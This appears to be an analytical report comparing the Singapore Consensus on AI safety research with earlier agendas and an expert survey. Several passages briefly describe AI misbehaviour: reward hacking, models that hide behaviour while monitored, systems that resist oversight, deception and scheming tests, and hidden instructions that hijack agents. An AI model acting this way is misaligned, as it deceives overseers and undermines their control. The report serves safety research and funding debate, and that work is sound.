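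AI developers may find it even easier than airlines to keep quiet about failures, because a plane crash is hard to hide, while a model that misbehaves inside a company's own computers may leave no trace outside. Aviation is good evidence that competitors benefit from pooling accident data, but it also suggests that someone has to make them contribute.

Singapore's government has begun to use the analogy in this broader way. In September 2026, Teo, the digital minister, suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with layers of safeguards and standards (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

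### What rivals share in practice

At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then test secure ways of exchanging it.

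Wong wanted the scheme to include near misses that existing laws may not require anyone to report. He also pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models also see failures. Asking these users for reports is a sensible way around developers' incentives to withhold information, because a hospital or bank that reports a faulty chatbot doesn't lose any advantage in building AI.

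The scheme would be voluntary. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, said experts would hold further talks but did not set a timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). So far, the scheme is evidence that some governments want to share, but it does not show whether companies will.

Government AI safety institutes have tested models together. Bucknall and colleagues cite a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model by the American and British institutes in 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also ran a pilot exercise using British and Singaporean testing software. But Britain and the United States are close allies, and China did not belong to the network, so these tests provide little evidence about whether geopolitical rivals can cooperate.

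Direct competitors have also agreed to share some information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. This is closer to what the Consensus proposes, but the members were all American, and outsiders cannot see how much they share.

American and Chinese academics cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of these papers have no foreign co-author. Academics usually publish their results anyway, so they have less to lose by working together than companies do.

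### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy abilities that were expensive to develop.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). An Alibaba employee had contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus months earlier.

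Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers considered it one factor among several.

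The 2025 edition of the Consensus listed "resistance to harmful distillation" as a research goal. Tegmark and colleagues gave security reasons for it, including that attackers can practise on a copy and then use what they learn against the original. They proposed research on detecting distillation and on making a model's outputs less useful for training. They noted that existing methods could not do this at scale without making the model much worse. They did not label the topic an area of mutual interest, and the 2026 edition has no matching passage.

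Rivals can agree that a problem belongs on a safety agenda and still have opposite interests in solving it. Research on preventing distillation, for example, can make AI more secure, but it also protects the companies with the best models from those trying to catch up. An American developer that shared its detection methods with the companies it suspected of copying its models would help them avoid detection.

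The dispute also makes some other kinds of cooperation harder. Outside testers need to ask a model many questions, and a rival could train its own model on the answers. Developers that fear this have a reason to refuse joint testing or keep detailed test records private. They can still agree on risk thresholds or categories of incident without sharing a model's outputs.

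## How the report differs from earlier research agendas

Researchers had been listing open problems in AI safety for nearly a decade before the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*. Some of those lists already used layers, and some had co-authors from competing companies. The *Singapore Consensus* cites 13 frameworks as sources besides the International AI Safety Report, including work by Anwar, Hendrycks and Google DeepMind.

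### Agendas from 2016 to 2024

In 2016, much of the public debate about AI accidents concerned superintelligent machines. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked for problems that researchers could test on the systems of the time. They chose five and sorted them by where in the design process things go wrong, using an imaginary cleaning robot as an example.

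The designer of a cleaning robot may give it the wrong goal. The robot might then knock over a vase to clean faster (a side effect), or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). The designer may also know the right goal but be unable to check it often enough. The robot then has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones without asking each time, a problem called scalable oversight. The robot may also do harm while it is learning, by pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket, or later, by using habits from one workplace in another where they are dangerous.

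This scheme covers only accidents. Amodei and his co-authors supported work on security and policy but left it out, so their agenda doesn't deal with people who misuse a working system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real-world cases to find what such frameworks miss. The Singapore Consensus covers misuse throughout, and also covers whether a company has a process for acting on a warning.

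*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) used a layered picture four years before the Singapore Consensus. It divided the field into four problems, which one figure shows as slices of Swiss cheese. The problems are robustness (withstanding attacks and rare events), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment (building models that pursue human values) and systemic safety (using machine learning to protect the surroundings of AI systems, for instance against cyberattacks).

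Hendrycks and colleagues divided research by kind, whereas the Singapore Consensus mostly arranges it by stage, from assessing a system to building it and then watching it in use. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues put both scanning a model for hidden abilities and spotting malicious users under monitoring. The Singapore Consensus puts scanning under risk assessment, and it put spotting malicious users under control in 2025 and under societal resilience in 2026. Arranging research by stage makes it easier to see who has to act and when, but it also makes it unclear where a content filter belongs.

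Hendrycks and his co-authors also anticipated evaluation awareness in the 2021 agenda. They described simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" while researchers monitored them, and warned that advanced AI might learn to hide its behaviour too.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) gives a much longer list, with 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. It groups the challenges into scientific understanding of language models, methods for developing and deploying them, and sociotechnical problems, which involve society as well as the technology. The team included researchers from Peking University and many American and European universities.

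### Google DeepMind's approach

In April 2025, a month before the first Singapore Consensus, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The company's researchers sorted severe risks by cause into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrated on the first two.

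Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Better training and oversight should produce an aligned model, and monitoring and access controls should limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. These closely match development and control in the Singapore Consensus.

The table compares these agendas with the two editions.

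| Agenda | Organising principle | Writers or contributors | Ranks priorities? | Identifies what rivals can share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Where in the design process an accident starts | Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley | No, but selects five problems ready for experiments | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Four problems, pictured as layers | Berkeley, Google, OpenAI | No, and argues that all four are necessary | No |
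| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | Three categories of challenge | Mostly universities, including one in China | No | Not in its abstract |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025 | Cause of harm, with two lines of defence against misalignment | Google DeepMind | Focuses on two of four risks | Not in its abstract |
| *Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | Three areas, as defence in depth | American companies, Chinese academics, officials and others | No | Yes, with four labels |
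| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Four areas, as defence in depth | American and Chinese companies, academics, officials and others | No, but highlights urgent topics | Yes, with seven labels |

### What is new

Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called for cooperation before the Singapore Consensus did.

The premise behind "areas of mutual interest" also predates the report. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "everyone loses" when an especially severe accident happens, and the conclusion of the 2026 edition repeats their image of accidents that "cast a shadow". But they drew a different lesson from that premise. The Singapore Consensus cites Boeing as a company that cooperates with its rival on safety, whereas the 2021 paper cited it as an example of competition making products less safe, because Boeing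 had taken shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. The paper's remedy was a larger community of safety researchers, whose work would make safe systems cheaper to build.

The Singapore Consensus might be the first technical agenda to have contributors from rival companies and countries and also label particular topics as worth sharing. Parts of that combination had appeared before. Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote the 2016 and 2021 agendas with academics, and the 2024 agenda had contributors from China and the United States, though none of its listed affiliations is a leading AI company.

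Government officials also contributed to both editions of the Singapore Consensus, while the three agendas published before 2025 list none among their contributors. But employees of Chinese companies joined only in 2026, so the claim about rival companies from rival countries is fully true only of the second edition.

The labels have a close precedent in the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, which compared four broad areas of research. The Singapore Consensus instead labels individual topics in a general research agenda, where people reading about the technical problems will see the labels. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* presented competitors' self-interest as a key argument of the first edition, with risk thresholds as the example.

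This is a small addition. Most topics have no label, the reasons for the labels usually take up a sentence or two, and the contributors did not promise to share anything.

### Priorities without a ranking

Both editions have "research priorities" in the title, but neither ranks them. In *Expert Survey*, published in the same month as the first edition, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) noted that several overviews of the field, including the Singapore Consensus and the 2024 agenda, did not try to rank research directions. (Joe O'Brien, who led the survey, is not the O'Brien of the data-filtering experiment.) The survey team warned that without a ranking, funders and new researchers may follow the most visible laboratories or current fashion and neglect work that would reduce risk more.

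The 2026 edition partly concedes the point. Its conclusion reports "a high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities" but adds that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the objectives. Both can be true if contributors agreed that each topic matters but not on which should come first.

The 2026 edition gives more guidance than the previous one. Its executive summary identifies three concerns that became critical over the past year: growing misuse, open-weight models that nearly match the best closed ones, and AI systems that resist oversight. The note for policymakers lists the research directions that experts consider most urgent in each of seven policy areas.

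| Policy area | Examples of research the 2026 edition calls for |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of hacking ability; tools that help defenders fix flaws faster |
| Biological and chemical security | Uplift studies; filters that keep weapons-related text out of training data |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Ways to remove a model's ability to create fake nude images; measuring how often abuse occurs |
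| Mental health and consumer protection | Measuring how readily models affirm harmful beliefs; cautious trials like those for new medicines |
| AI agents in the economy | Defences against hidden instructions that hijack agents; tests of several agents working together |
| Open-weight models | Testing what a model can do after someone retrains it for harm; tracing where harmful models came from |
| Loss of control and automated AI development | Checking the AI systems that supervise other AI; measuring how much AI research is automated |

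A funder with money set aside for cyber defence can use this list more easily than the main chapters. But the list does not rank the seven areas, so it does not help a funder choose between cyber defence and child safety. More research may not be the best use of money for child safety, where the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt safeguards.

Five needs recur across all seven areas: agreed risk thresholds, secure arrangements for outside testing, checks on how organisations manage risk, shared incident reporting, and hardware-enabled mechanisms. A funder who wanted to help in several areas at once could start with these. The Singapore Consensus also labels three of them (thresholds, incident reporting and hardware) as areas of mutual interest.

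### A survey that ranked research

O'Brien and colleagues ranked areas of research, which the Singapore Consensus does not do. Working for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, based mainly on the 2024 agenda. They invited 515 researchers to take part between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 did. Roughly half of those who gave their background were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits.

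Participants chose the fields they knew and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers called the average ratings "importance" and "tractability" and multiplied them to get a "promise" score out of 25.

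These were the five highest scores:

| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
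| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means little because so few people rated each area. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its average importance would have been 4.67 and its score about 19.8 (4.67 × 4.25), which would have put it third. The researchers dropped 29 areas because they had too few ratings, and they describe the results as directional.

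The scores are also hard to compare across areas. Participants rated only the areas they knew, so different people scored different areas, and specialists may rate their own field highly. No participant was asked to weigh all 105 areas against each other.

The broader pattern among the top ten areas is more reliable than their order. Six of them involve better tests for dangerous capabilities. One area of this kind, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, scored 18.59 with 16 ratings. The 2026 edition likewise says that better evaluations of dangerous capabilities may be critical within months.

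The most promising research is not necessarily the easiest to share, since Bucknall and colleagues placed evaluations among the riskier areas for cooperation. One survey participant feared that research on predicting new abilities, the top-ranked area, could help developers create them. A funder who wants research that rivals can safely do together might therefore choose differently from one who only wants to reduce risk.

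### The case for a broad list

Hendrycks and colleagues made the main argument for breadth, which is that safety requires work on all four of their problems. A perfectly aligned model can still fail in an unusual situation, and attackers can break into the software that runs it. People also need to watch for unexpected abilities. If the layers protect against different failures, funding only the few top-ranked topics will leave some failures uncovered.

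Hendrycks wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter* that the problems in the 2021 paper needed thousands of researchers. He wanted more than a third of the machine-learning research community to work on safety. A field of that size could work on many problems at once, and a long list would help people with different skills find useful work.

That is a good reason for the field as a whole to cover every area, but it doesn't settle how much funding each should get. A government planning a national programme can fund many areas, while a foundation with $10 million has to choose. A list was also more practical, because more than 100 contributors would probably have found a ranking much harder to accept.

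A ranking can also undervalue work that is slow or expensive. Survey participants gave access control and hardening interfaces against attack 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. They also rated protecting model weights as important but hard to advance. O'Brien and his co-authors acknowledge that their limit of $10 million over two years puts such work at a disadvantage, and they list it separately as a long-term opportunity.

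Some safety research also has to start before the need for it is obvious. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite an estimate from a report on military aircraft that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions are made early in a system's development. They add that even solutions approved by experts need to be tested over time. In the nineteenth century, for example, mathematicians accepted a proof of the four-colour theorem for years before someone found the flaw.
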